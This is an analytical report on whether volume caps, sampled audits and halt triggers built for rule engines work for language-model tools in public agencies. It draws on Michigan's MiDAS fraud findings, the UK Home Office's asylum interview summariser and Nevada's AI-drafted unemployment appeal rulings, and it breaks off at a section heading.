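# Whether caps, audits and halt triggers designed for rule engines work on language-model agents in public agencies

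## Caps, audits and halts on a rule engine, and the Michigan case

Automated decision-making in public administration means using software to decide, or help decide, people's claims to an agency for things such as unemployment pay, asylum or medical treatment. For decades the usual tool has been the rule engine, which is software that applies fixed, written conditions to a case and gives the same output for the same input. In a rule engine for unemployment pay, an official might write the condition "refuse if the claimant earned less than a set sum last year", which a colleague can then read.

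A language model contains no such list. It is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text in response to an instruction, and nobody has written down the conditions under which it gives one answer rather than another. Public agencies have tried such models in casework since 2024. A model that only returns text to an official is an assistant. A language-model agent can also read files, call tools (such as a database search, an online form or an email account) and take several steps towards a task, choosing some of them itself.

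The software's role in a case matters as much as the kind of software it is. The most limited role is summarising a file, as a British Home Office tool does for asylum interviews. A model can also draft documents, such as rulings on unemployment appeals in Nevada. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Colorado's unemployment office that suggests topics to follow up and then words the questions; an adjudicator edits the questions and decides the claim. In a larger role, a model recommends an outcome that an official accepts or rejects. A model can also decide the case itself, so that its output takes effect without anyone's approval, and it can go on to carry out the decision by sending the notice, stopping the payment or taking money back. A rule engine can fill any of these roles too, and Michigan's decided cases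 and carried out much of what followed.

Most pilots with language models keep human sign-off, meaning that an official must approve an output before it takes effect. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, warn that this can cause approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests approve them by reflex. They propose sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much harm they would do, then blocking the dangerous ones, allowing the low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person. In an agency, the actions that most need human review are adverse decisions, which deny, cut or reclaim something or accuse someone.

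Three other controls work whether or not an official reads each case. A volume cap limits how many decisions or actions a system may take in a period, or before someone checks its work. In a sampled audit, a scorer judges whether each decision in a random sample was right. In some designs the scorer is itself a model. A halt trigger, also called a circuit breaker, stops the system or sends its cases to staff when a preset condition is met, such as a sudden jump in refusals. All three aim to shrink the blast radius, meaning how many people one fault can harm, and how badly, before someone stops it. Huang and Zhou apply the same idea to agents, with nested limits that run from an isolated workspace out to rate limits and budget caps. They note that tighter limits also reduce what the agent can do.

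How well caps, audits and halts work depends on the kind of error. A systematic error is one fault that gives the same wrong result in every case that meets its condition. Varied errors differ from case to case and share no condition that anyone could use to list them. After a systematic error, staff can correct the fault and then replay past cases, which means running them through the system again to reproduce or correct its results. Michigan's unemployment agency made systematic errors on a very large scale, and reviewers, judges and auditors have since documented them in unusual detail.

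### How the Michigan system found fraud

Michigan was short of money when it turned to automation. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that unemployment peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, that the Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's Auditor General thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The state bought a $47 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), and put it into service in late 2013.

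In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, five claimants sued the system's contractors and agency staff in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Judge David Lawson described how the fraud module worked and called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The module was a rule engine in the strict sense. FAST Enterprises configured the software, and the agency supplied its "logic trees", branching conditions that led from the facts of a claim to a finding.

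The process began when the software compared the wages employers reported with those claimants declared and flagged discrepancies. Some discrepancies arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and claimants by the week, and the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its thirteen weeks. If a woman earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the remaining seven, the agency's method would assign her $300 for every week, including the seven for which she truthfully declared no wages.

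After the flag, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic contact had ten days to reply, and the rest had fourteen. If no reply came in time, the logic trees treated the claimant as having knowingly misled the agency. Many people never saw the form. Gerdes (2016) explains in *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues*, a paper for bankruptcy lawyers, that it usually went to an online account long after the person had stopped drawing benefits and had no reason to log in.

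Replying did not always prevent a fraud finding. The form asked whether claimants had intentionally given false information and why they had felt entitled to the benefits. Gerdes quotes the Auditor General's April 2016 audit, which said that a claimant who answered "no" to the first question was still found to have committed fraud if they ticked any of three of the seven listed reasons under the second. The auditors said that some answers, such as needing the money, might not support a finding of deceit. Fraud under this law requires intent, which the software could not establish.

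The fraud finding usually came at night. The claimant then received notices of fraud that did not explain why the agency thought it was deliberate, and a bill for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. The claimant had thirty days to appeal. After that, the software sent a demand letter, and if the claimant did not pay, it issued claims on their state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages.

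According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, and the hearing office returned the matter to the agency, which still intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. The agency did not conclude that he had been eligible until September 2015, when it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

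Staff could carry out every step except issuing the questionnaire, but they used the same logic trees to make findings, so their involvement did not provide a second opinion. It is also unclear how often staff were involved. In the file of Kristen Mendyk, one of the five claimants, status changes that happened within seconds, late in the evening, were labeled "batch", which marked automatic steps, but an agency witness attributed the finding to an examiner.

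CSG Government Solutions, a consultant on the project, had recommended a better design to the agency, in which the software would propose a decision and an examiner would review it. But the review would have favored the software's decision, because examiners would have had to refer a case to a manager only when they disagreed. CSG also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, and that reluctance was almost the only check in the old process.

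### What the reviews found and what the state repaid

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after about 22 months. In 2016, it rechecked some of the system's output with the U.S. Department of Labor. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the system had flagged 53,633 cases, the state had reviewed 22,427 of them, and 20,965 of those were not fraud. That is 93%, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December. The usual summary, about 22,000 findings and 93% of them wrong, is therefore accurate for this first round of review.

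*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published by the agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, gives the review's final result for 49,910 people. The review covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and it separated those the computer had decided alone from those an investigator had also handled.

| Review | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
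|---|---|---|
| First round, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, August 2017: computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, August 2017: begun by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the 40,195 include the first 22,427, the agency reversed about three quarters of the rest, so the first round was not representative of the whole. The final percentages imply roughly 44,000 reversed findings across both groups. Carr's figure of approximately 40,000 people wrongly accused is harder to confirm, because the state counted reversed cases rather than people, one person could have several cases, and some of the 49,910 had their findings upheld.

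The Talent Investment Agency reported that in most of the reversed fraud cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The fraud accusations and resulting penalties were wrong, but some of the underlying debt was real.

The 44% in the investigators' group is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on a human in the loop. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, analyses part of this group. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 such cases and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals the cause was the averaging of quarterly wages, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. Because staff and software both used this shortcut, it accounts for about 4,900 accusations in cases where staff had some part. Not all of these reversals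 proved the claimant innocent, since the agency reversed such a finding unless the employer produced a weekly breakdown, and employers often failed to. A further 15% of the reversals came from simply reaching the claimant and asking for more information.

The state repaid the money slowly. It had returned $5.4 million by December 2016, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Many reversals required no refund because the agency had never collected the penalty; among the cases that staff had handled, a refund was due in only 13% of reversals. In a separate federal suit, Zynda v. Arwood, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. The legislature later prohibited fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

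Damages took longer still. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that he and others could claim damages from the state for violating its constitution. That October the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement, which the Court of Claims approved in January 2024. An earlier ruling had limited the class to about 3,000 people, those from whom the agency first took money on or after March 9, 2015. Carr describes foreclosures, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and credit checks that people still fail years afterwards. The agency's supervisors were not held liable because, according to Justia's summary of the federal appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

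### What an audit, a cap and a halt would have done

If a fault affects 5% of cases, a random sample of *n* cases contains no faulty ones with probability 0.95 to the power *n*. At 59 cases this probability is 0.0485, so an audit of 59 has just over a 95% chance of including at least one faulty case. For a fault in a share *p* of cases, the sample needed for a 95% chance is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, which gives 299 cases when the fault affects 1%. The size of the caseload hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so auditing 59 cases works about as well for half a million decisions as for ten thousand.

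An auditor of a rule engine needs little more than one faulty case. The auditor can trace it back through the logic tree to the condition that produced it, and every other case that meets that condition has the same fault.

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that the scorer always recognises the fault. A scorer who misses it half the time would detect it in only 2.5% of cases and would need 119 audits. A lack of independence can be harder to notice. The Auditor General's staff examined 60 of the 60,324 fraud findings that the agency issued between October 2013 and March 2015, close to the 59 audits in the example. In 46 of the 60, the claimant had never answered the agency's request for information, but those 46 findings belonged to only 22 people. An agency that wants 59 independent audits should therefore sample people rather than findings.

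Even so, a sample of 60 findings was enough to show that about three quarters of them rested on a lack of response. But the audit came out in April 2016, eight months after the system was switched off. At the 85% error rate found in the final review, a random check of three cases in the first week would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one false accusation.

A volume cap forces an early audit. If the agency had allowed MiDAS only 500 fraud findings until auditors had reported on a sample, about 465 of them would have been false at the 93% rate of the first review. That review alone identified 20,965 false findings. MiDAS made 60,324 findings in eighteen months, or about 110 a day, so it would have reached the cap in the first week.

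That pace also shows why auditing by the calendar is a poor substitute for a cap on the number of decisions. Magesh and colleagues note that federal and state teams already audit a random selection of unemployment decisions every quarter. At its average speed, MiDAS produced about 10,000 fraud findings a quarter, so about that many would have gone out before the first quarterly audit was complete. A cap on decisions limits the damage however fast the software runs.

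A cap on adverse findings delays correct ones too while the system waits for its auditors, so the agency recovers some overpayments later. That is a small loss for debts that were often a year or more old. A cap on approvals would leave unemployed people waiting for money, so an agency has good reason to cap adverse decisions tightly and approvals loosely or not at all.

A halt trigger could have used several figures. Fraud accusations rose 500% shortly after the launch, according to materials that Gerdes and others prepared for the bankruptcy bar. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reported. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016), which covers an earlier report by the Auditor General, states that judges affirmed the agency in only 8% of appealed fraud cases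 and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. It also states that the backlog of appeals rose to more than 26,000 in April 2015.

These signals differ in speed. People who appeal are not a random sample, so the 8% does not estimate the overall error rate. A rule such as "stop if judges uphold fewer than half of the findings" would not need that estimate, but it would act late. A claimant has to receive the notice, appeal, and wait for a hearing, and the faulty findings added to the backlog, which made the wait longer. A trigger on the number of findings per week would have fired within weeks of the launch, before any judge had seen a case. It would also have fired if fraud had really risen, which is acceptable if the trigger only starts an audit.

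All this depends on the scorer asking the right question, and the Michigan case is less encouraging on that point. The logic trees were the agency's policy, so an auditor who checked whether MiDAS had applied them correctly would have found that it had, case after case. The Auditor General acknowledged that the agency's attempts to reach claimants met the state and federal requirements in force, but still concluded that due process required further attempts. The Department of Labor disallowed the averaging of wages only later. It would have been more useful to ask whether the file contained evidence that the claimant had meant to deceive, and someone outside the unit that wrote the rules was more likely to ask that.

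### What the controls rely on

Caps, audits and halts suit a system like MiDAS because the same input gives the same output, faults repeat identically, a scorer can look up the right answer, and staff can replay past cases.

Auditing a single case on a rule engine is useful because the engine gives the same output for the same inputs. Two claimants with the same wages, dates and ticked boxes receive the same finding, even if the engine processes their claims hundreds of nights apart. An audit from October therefore still holds in March if nobody has changed the rules, and an agency can reasonably lift the cap after a clean result.

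A rule engine repeats a fault identically in every case it affects, so once the 59 audits reveal a fault that touches 5% of cases, repairing one condition removes it from all of them. The same repetition made the harm in Michigan so large, because nothing varied from case to case that might have let some claimants through.

The right answer was available in Michigan, with the reservation about scorers. An employer's weekly payroll shows whether a claimant worked in a given week. Nobody can look up whether she intended to deceive, but it is possible to check whether the agency had any evidence that she did, and that was enough to decide most of these findings.

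Replay is the property the state used least well. The software and the records still existed after August 2015, and with them the means to pick out every finding that rested on averaged wages or an unanswered questionnaire and suspend all of those at once. The state instead had the cases reviewed in batches, and finished two years after the switch-off. (Whether an agency can list everyone a fault affected turns out to be a strong reason for preferring written rules.)

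A language model's wording can change from one run to the next, nobody can point to the condition behind a wrong answer, and many of its tasks, such as summarising an interview, have no single right result. These differences from a rule engine don't prove that the model's errors are varied rather than systematic, or that the controls must fail. A model might make the same mistake every time it meets a certain kind of file, in which case the Michigan arithmetic would apply almost unchanged. If its errors are varied, 59 audits without a mistake would still indicate an error rate below 5%, but finding a mistake in one case would give the agency very little help in identifying other people affected. Experiments that give agents public-service records can measure how much the errors vary.

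## The Home Office tool that summarises asylum interviews

People who claim asylum in the United Kingdom explain in an interview what they fear and why. An official of the Home Office, the British interior ministry, then decides from the transcript and other evidence whether to grant protection. A wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and since April 2026 officials have had a language model to summarise them.

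The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) condenses information from a finished interview transcript into a short document for the official. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on Microsoft's cloud, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 briefing by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. ACS does not recommend an outcome, and the official decides the claim. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about conditions in claimants' home countries.

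Every sentence in a summary can be accurate while the summary leaves out the arrest on which the whole claim depends.

### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots. In May and June 2024, 60 officials worked with summaries and 15 without. In September and October, 45 worked with summaries and 15 without. All worked in the same two decision-making units, which the department chose because they were available. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

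Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. The department reports this as a 32% saving, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Participants logged their own cases, so the result depends on their records. Several said the summary worked as a refresher. Others saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left references out of the pilot to keep the tool technically simple.

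The survey results come from the 26 officials who replied after the first phase. Only 6 replied after the second, so the department set those responses aside. The 23% of first-phase respondents who were "not fully confident" in the summaries were six people. Even if the 26 were a random draw from all users, the true share could be anywhere between about 11% and 42%. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information.

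To see whether the tool made decisions worse, reviewers checked a dip-sample of decisions from each group. They judged a similar proportion sound in both, and none of the faults they recorded concerned the tool. The department did not publish the size of the dip-sample. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases, chance could have put the two groups about ten percentage points apart, so the tool could have made decisions noticeably worse or better without the pilot detecting it.

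### Every summary in the pilot had passed a check

The sample size is a smaller problem than the screening of summaries before officials saw them. Technical specialists read every summary first and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the ordinary way. The finding on decision quality therefore covers only officials who read summaries that a specialist had approved, and does not show what officials would have done with the other 9%.

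Full inspection of this kind measures the error rate and also stops faulty summaries, whereas a sampled audit only measures the rate. If 9% of summaries are faulty and specialists read 1 in 50, then 49 of every 50 faulty summaries still reach an official. In the Home Office pilot, a specialist checked every summary, but that check did not carry over to live use.

Specialists in the pilot could have scored each summary, kept the scores to themselves and passed on every summary, including the faulty ones. Comparing the decisions that followed good and bad summaries would have shown how often officials notice a fault, which the rollout depends on. This design would have cost more than the actual pilot, and a second official would have had to reread the full transcript before any refusal went out.

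The screening may also have let errors through. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) relays a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them incorrect information. The published evaluation has no such figure. If Context is right, either the officials applied a stricter standard than the specialists or the specialists missed things. (Scorers who disagree about the same text are a large part of the story in Colorado's trial of AI help with unemployment claims.)

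The department called the pilots small. It recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring it continuously in the early stages, and evaluating it fully afterwards.

### The rollout and the dispute over it

In March 2026, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, from the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), sets out their reasoning. They argue that claimants have a common-law right to know that the department is using AI on their claim and to see the summary, so not telling them is probably unlawful. They also argue that officials must weigh all the relevant evidence, and one who relies on a summary may overlook some of it. A faulty summary could also lead to a decision based on a material error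 of fact, and officials are not required to compare it with the transcript. The barristers add that the department may have had a heightened duty to investigate the tools' accuracy before using them. The opinion was written for a campaigning client and is not binding unless a court adopts it.

On 20 April 2026, the Home Office minister Alex Norris answered a parliamentary question about error rates by repeating the pilot figures (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). He added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods, and that ACS was not yet in operational use.

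ACS became operational on 27 April. The next day Norris answered a second question, about how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In that answer, also titled *Asylum* (2026), he said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding, and that routine quality checks ask whether they considered every document. He said the department had specialist testing and an inbox for reporting errors for its policy search tool, and that the same approach for ACS "is being set out". So the department had not finished designing the monitoring when ACS went live, and Norris mentioned no check on individual summaries before use.

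The Home Office has held to the same defence since. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), it told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation, and that it will publish updated evaluations. This establishes who makes the decision, but the barristers' objection is about what that person has read. Alsherif and Deen note in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that an official can obey the rule to read everything without ever comparing the summary with the transcript.

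Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the pilot's 23-minute figure is for time spent reviewing transcripts, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the record. That is probably too strong, since someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster. But it would be surprising if a tool cut reviewing time by a third without affecting how closely people read, and the pilots did not test for such an effect. Officials' over-reliance on drafts is easier to observe in Nevada's drafted rulings on unemployment appeals.

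EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries from live use between April and July 2026. They failed 22% on a first review, then took 56 summaries to a second review and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the original 203. If the sample was random and only those 30 count as failures, the true failure rate was probably between 10% and 20%. The pilot's 9% is just below that range. This does not prove that the tool got worse, because the specialists may have applied a different standard.

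Illingworth quotes the standard from a freedom of information reply. The marking form has five criteria. A summary fails if specialists judge it not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. A specialist who notices a grave omission may well judge the summary not useful, so some omissions will count indirectly. Still, an orderly, true summary that lacks one decisive fact could pass.

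Open Rights Group objects that 203 summaries are only about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases in that period. This is a weak criticism of the measurement because, as the Michigan arithmetic showed, the size of the caseload hardly affects what a random sample can detect. 203 checks are enough to show that the failure rate is well above zero. The low percentage still matters because nobody except the deciding official had looked at the remaining summaries.

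The inbox was much worse than the sample at finding failures, and a halt trigger that relied on it would never have fired. Illingworth reports that it received seven messages in four months, while the specialists found 45 failures on first review in 203 summaries. Officials who do not compare a summary with the transcript cannot notice an omission, and a busy official who does notice one may work around it.

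Bot Mutiny reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who inspects this part of the Home Office, has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it was considering.

### Why checking decisions can miss a faulty summary

The Home Office audits a routine sample of asylum decisions, with a target of 2%, and scores each from 1 to 5 in a quality-assurance program (Tuckett, 2026, *An inspection of asylum casework*). A score of 1 or 2 is satisfactory. A 3 means at least one significant error, and a 4 means a critical error in a decision that was probably still right. A 5 means that the outcome was probably wrong, or that a critical error involved a matter such as safeguarding.

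In the year to October 2025, before ACS went live, inspectors counted 3,040 decisions in this sample. They found 54% satisfactory, 40% unsatisfactory with the right outcome, and 6% in the lowest category. The Home Office's analysis found 62% satisfactory for the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

If the summaries caused one more seriously wrong decision in every hundred, the share of decisions in the lowest category would rise from 6% to 7%. Two yearly samples of 3,040 can differ by about 1.2 points through chance alone, so the auditors could not tell this rise from random variation.

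The scorer may also be unable to see that the summary caused an error. For example, a claimant might say on page 38 of her transcript that the police detained her brother and asked for her by name, and the summary might leave this out. An official who reads the summary closely and the transcript quickly might then refuse the claim because nothing seems to suggest that the authorities know of her. If the refusal letter is coherent and cites the right country policy, a scorer who checks its reasoning will find no fault in it. A scorer who reads as far as page 38 will find the error, but would most likely record it as the official's failure to consider evidence because, as Illingworth reports, the mandatory quality check does not cover the summary.

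An outcome audit can find more when its question is more searching. In a review unrelated to ACS in August and September 2025, the department's Chief Casework Team checked whether 47 of 348 already issued decisions to grant asylum had enough evidence behind them. It found that 37 did not.

Appeals are a poor substitute because only people whom the department refused have a reason to appeal, and because at the time of the inspection the units could not use the department's case system to see the tribunal outcomes of their decisions.

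An audit of the summary itself has the opposite weakness of counting faults that hurt nobody. Most officials in Tuckett's survey said their units always or often used an "interview-decide" model, and an official who held the interview may well remember the brother. But decision-makers leave at a rate of about 42% a year. An official who inherits a departed colleague's file has only the documents, so the same missing sentence is far more dangerous. To learn how much harm its summaries do, an agency needs to run both audits on the same cases and see which faulty summaries led to faulty decisions.

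### What it costs to check the summaries

To score a summary for omissions, a specialist has to read the transcript. If this takes as long as it took the comparison group in the pilots, each check would take about 72 minutes, roughly three times the 23 minutes that the tool saves. The pilot's estimate of the saving doesn't include checking, because it covers only the time of the officials deciding the claims. The department could check about a third of all summaries before the checks used up the time saved.

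Sampling takes far less work, and it measures the overall error rate as well for a language model as for a rule engine. If 36 summaries in a random sample of 400 (9%) are faulty, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 400), or about 2.8 points, so the true rate probably lies between 6% and 12%. The estimate would be the same whether the 36 summaries shared one fault or had 36 unrelated ones.

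Finding one particular kind of error is much harder. Suppose the model omits a relative's detention from 1 summary in 1,000 because the claimant mentioned it late in the interview. By the formula from the Michigan example, reviewers would need to check 2,995 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing this omission at least once. A sample of 400 would probably miss it.

| Summaries checked | Margin on a 9% error rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 omission | Specialist time at 72 minutes each |
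|---|---|---|---|
| 203 (the April–July sample) | ±3.9 points | 18% | 244 hours |
| 400 | ±2.8 points | 33% | 480 hours |
| 3,000 | ±1.0 point | 95% | 3,600 hours |

The 3,000 checks in the last row would take one person about two years, which is manageable for a department of this size. Illingworth puts the caseload at an average of 17,515 cases a month. If every case had a summary that saved 23 minutes, the checks would take about half of the time saved in one month. The Home Office has not published the number of summaries, so this is a rough guide, but the department could check many more than 203 in four months.

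Finding the omission once would not fix it, however, because there is no written condition to correct. The specialists would have one example and a guess about what caused it. They could change the model's instructions, but they would need thousands more checks to confirm that the change had worked. To find the other claimants affected, they would have to compare old transcripts with old summaries. Rerunning the transcripts through the model would be quicker, but the new summaries might not repeat the old mistakes.

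At the pace of the first four months, collecting a sample of 3,000 would take nearly five years, and the tool may change in that time. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that Microsoft regularly updates and replaces the models on its cloud service, and that changes to the instructions can also alter the output. Checks on an earlier model are therefore weak evidence about its replacement.

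Some of the errors may be systematic. A model might handle one interpreter's phrasing badly, or shorten accounts from one region so that they lose their point. The department has not published how the faulty 9% were spread across nationalities and languages, and according to its evaluation, the pilots were too small to test outcomes for every group. A larger general sample would help little, because if one nationality accounts for 2% of claims, a random 400 will contain only about eight of its cases. The better design draws a fixed number of cases from each large group and extra cases from the small ones, then reports an error rate for each group.

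These calculations assume that scorers spot the omissions. Senior caseworkers who rechecked the technical specialists' work on decisions rated only 38% of it satisfactory in the year to October 2025, according to Tuckett, and some units did no rechecks. If the people scoring summaries miss half of the omissions, about 6,000 checks would be needed instead of 3,000.

Caps and halts are easier to apply here than in Michigan because stopping the tool causes little disruption. An official without a summary reads the transcript unaided, as everyone did before, and spends 23 minutes more on the case. The department could have released 2,000 summaries and waited for a sampled audit before releasing more. It could also have committed in advance to suspending the tool if significantly more than 9% of a sample failed. If the true failure rate were 9%, a random sample of 203 would contain about 18 failures,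 and the chance of 30 or more would be below 1%. The specialists found 45 on the first review and 30 on the second, so either count would have triggered a suspension. Norris mentioned no such threshold in either answer, and the tool stayed in use.

A halt would stop only the approved tool. Tuckett's inspectors found that officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT improperly in decision letters and interviews, and 15% of the 252 decision-makers in the survey said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Nobody samples the summaries those tools produce. Suspending ACS without restoring officials' reading time might push more of them to use unapproved tools.

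Claimants could find omissions with far less work than a specialist. They may correct the record of their interview, but the department neither shows them the summary nor tells them that one exists. The barristers want disclosure as a matter of fairness. Disclosure would also restore something close to the full inspection that the pilots had, carried out by the person best able to say what is missing. Translation and lawyers' time would cost money, and claimants have an interest in adding to their account as well as correcting it. But an official could check each proposed correction against the transcript passage the claimant cites, which takes much less than 72 minutes.

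## Nevada's drafted rulings on unemployment appeals

Nevada's unemployment agency uses a Google system that drafts the whole ruling on an appeal, including who wins, for a state employee to sign or change. This goes further than the British asylum summaries, which leave the official to decide the result. Unlike many asylum officials, though, the Nevada employee has the advantage of having heard the witnesses.

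Anyone who disputes a decision by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) on a benefit claim can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written ruling within 30 days. In June 2024, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* put the average time for writing up a case at three hours. DETR expected the new AI system to do it in five minutes.

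### From the hearing to the draft

DETR holds its hearings over Zoom, and the model receives a transcript along with the documents in the case. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, from September 2024, explains that Nevada built the system with Vertex AI, a Google cloud service for adapting existing models, rather than training its own model. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a database and adds them to the model's instructions before the model writes anything. Nevada's database holds the state's unemployment law and earlier appeals.

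The model then drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. If the referee agrees with the draft, they sign it and the ruling is issued. Otherwise they revise it, and DETR investigates the discrepancy. The model cannot issue a ruling, so it is an assistant rather than an agent.

Retrieval only helps if the search finds the right passage and the model applies it correctly. Gizmodo cites a study by Yale and Stanford researchers in which commercial legal research tools that used retrieval gave wrong or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The tools made these errors despite having access to the law, but they were 2024 products answering research questions, so the figures are a poor guide to a 2026 system that drafts one kind of ruling.

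The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (March 2026) reports that when DETR tested its system on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to an incorrect Nevada law and sometimes did not gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, DETR's director, said the agency had fixed both faults.

These faults are easier to contain than a missing sentence in an asylum summary. If the system keeps citing the wrong section of the law, staff can search every signed ruling for that citation. If the software logs which documents it loaded, staff can also list every case in which it skipped one. Neither method would find a draft that misreads a witness's answer, and replay would be as unreliable here as for the asylum summaries.

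Old appeals are a sensible test set, but the database also contains earlier appeals. Unless DETR removed the test cases from it, the search could have retrieved the original ruling for the model, and the test would then have measured copying.

### The agency's case and the delay

DETR had good reasons to want faster rulings. When Sewell took over in 2023, more than 40,000 appeals were pending, most of them left over from the pandemic. People who had lost their jobs went without money while they waited. Carl Stanfield, DETR's head of information technology, argued in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (May 2025) that hiring was not an easy solution, because referees need specialised legal knowledge. A hearing can last five hours, and a ruling with many witnesses and exhibits can take a day to write. Smart Cities Dive quotes a July 2024 memo in which the agency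 blamed "unforeseen staffing shortages" for disrupting its normal work.

The state's Board of Examiners (the governor, attorney general and secretary of state) approved a $1 million contract with Google in August 2024. DETR planned to launch the tool within several months, but Sewell later said that teaching it to make accurate rulings "is taking a lot longer than we thought". When AP (2026) reported in March 2026 that DETR was rolling out the tool, the agency was still some weeks from using it. The total price had risen to $2.6 million, of which the agency had spent $1.1 million.

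This timeline makes the agency's earlier claims of success hard to interpret. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, claims that the assistant had cut decision times by up to 75% and "significantly improved" consistency, but gives no error rate. In May 2025, Stanfield spoke as if referees were already using the tool and credited it with nearly clearing the backlog. But the backlog had fallen below 5,000 by September 2024, a month after the Board approved the contract. Any time savings before March 2026 probably came from tests or a limited trial, and something other than the tool must have cleared most of the queue.

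By September 2026 the system was in use, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). DETR has published no results from live use.

### What a 90% threshold proves

Under the contract's acceptance threshold, state employees had to judge at least 90% of the system's decisions correct in trials before the agency could use it. Sewell's agency wanted the true rate to be somewhat higher.

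Whether a threshold protects anyone depends on the number of trial cases, which DETR has not published. If the system gets 90 of 100 cases right, the usual 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%, so it might produce anywhere from 6 to 17 wrong drafts in every 100. With 360 of 400 right, the interval narrows to between 87% and 93%.

A weak system can also pass by luck. One that is right only 85% of the time has about a 10% chance of scoring 90 or better on 100 cases. If the agency tests it up to five times, using fresh cases each time and making adjustments that don't improve it, the chance of at least one pass rises to 41%. An agency that wanted to be 95% sure of a true rate of at least 90% would have to require 96 right out of 100. It should also decide in advance how many attempts to allow, and reserve some cases for the final test only.

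The score also doesn't show which cases the system gets wrong. If referees uphold the agency in 70% of appeals, a program that upheld every decision without reading the case would score 70%. The threshold also counts wrongful denials and wrongful payments equally, although only a denial can leave someone without rent money. A better contract would set a higher threshold for drafts that deny benefits.

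The scores also depend on what the scorers were asked to judge. A draft can reach the right outcome under the wrong statute, and an employee who checks only the outcome will count it as correct. Sewell himself pointed out that these rulings can end up in court, where the reasons matter too.

### Sign-off as a volume cap

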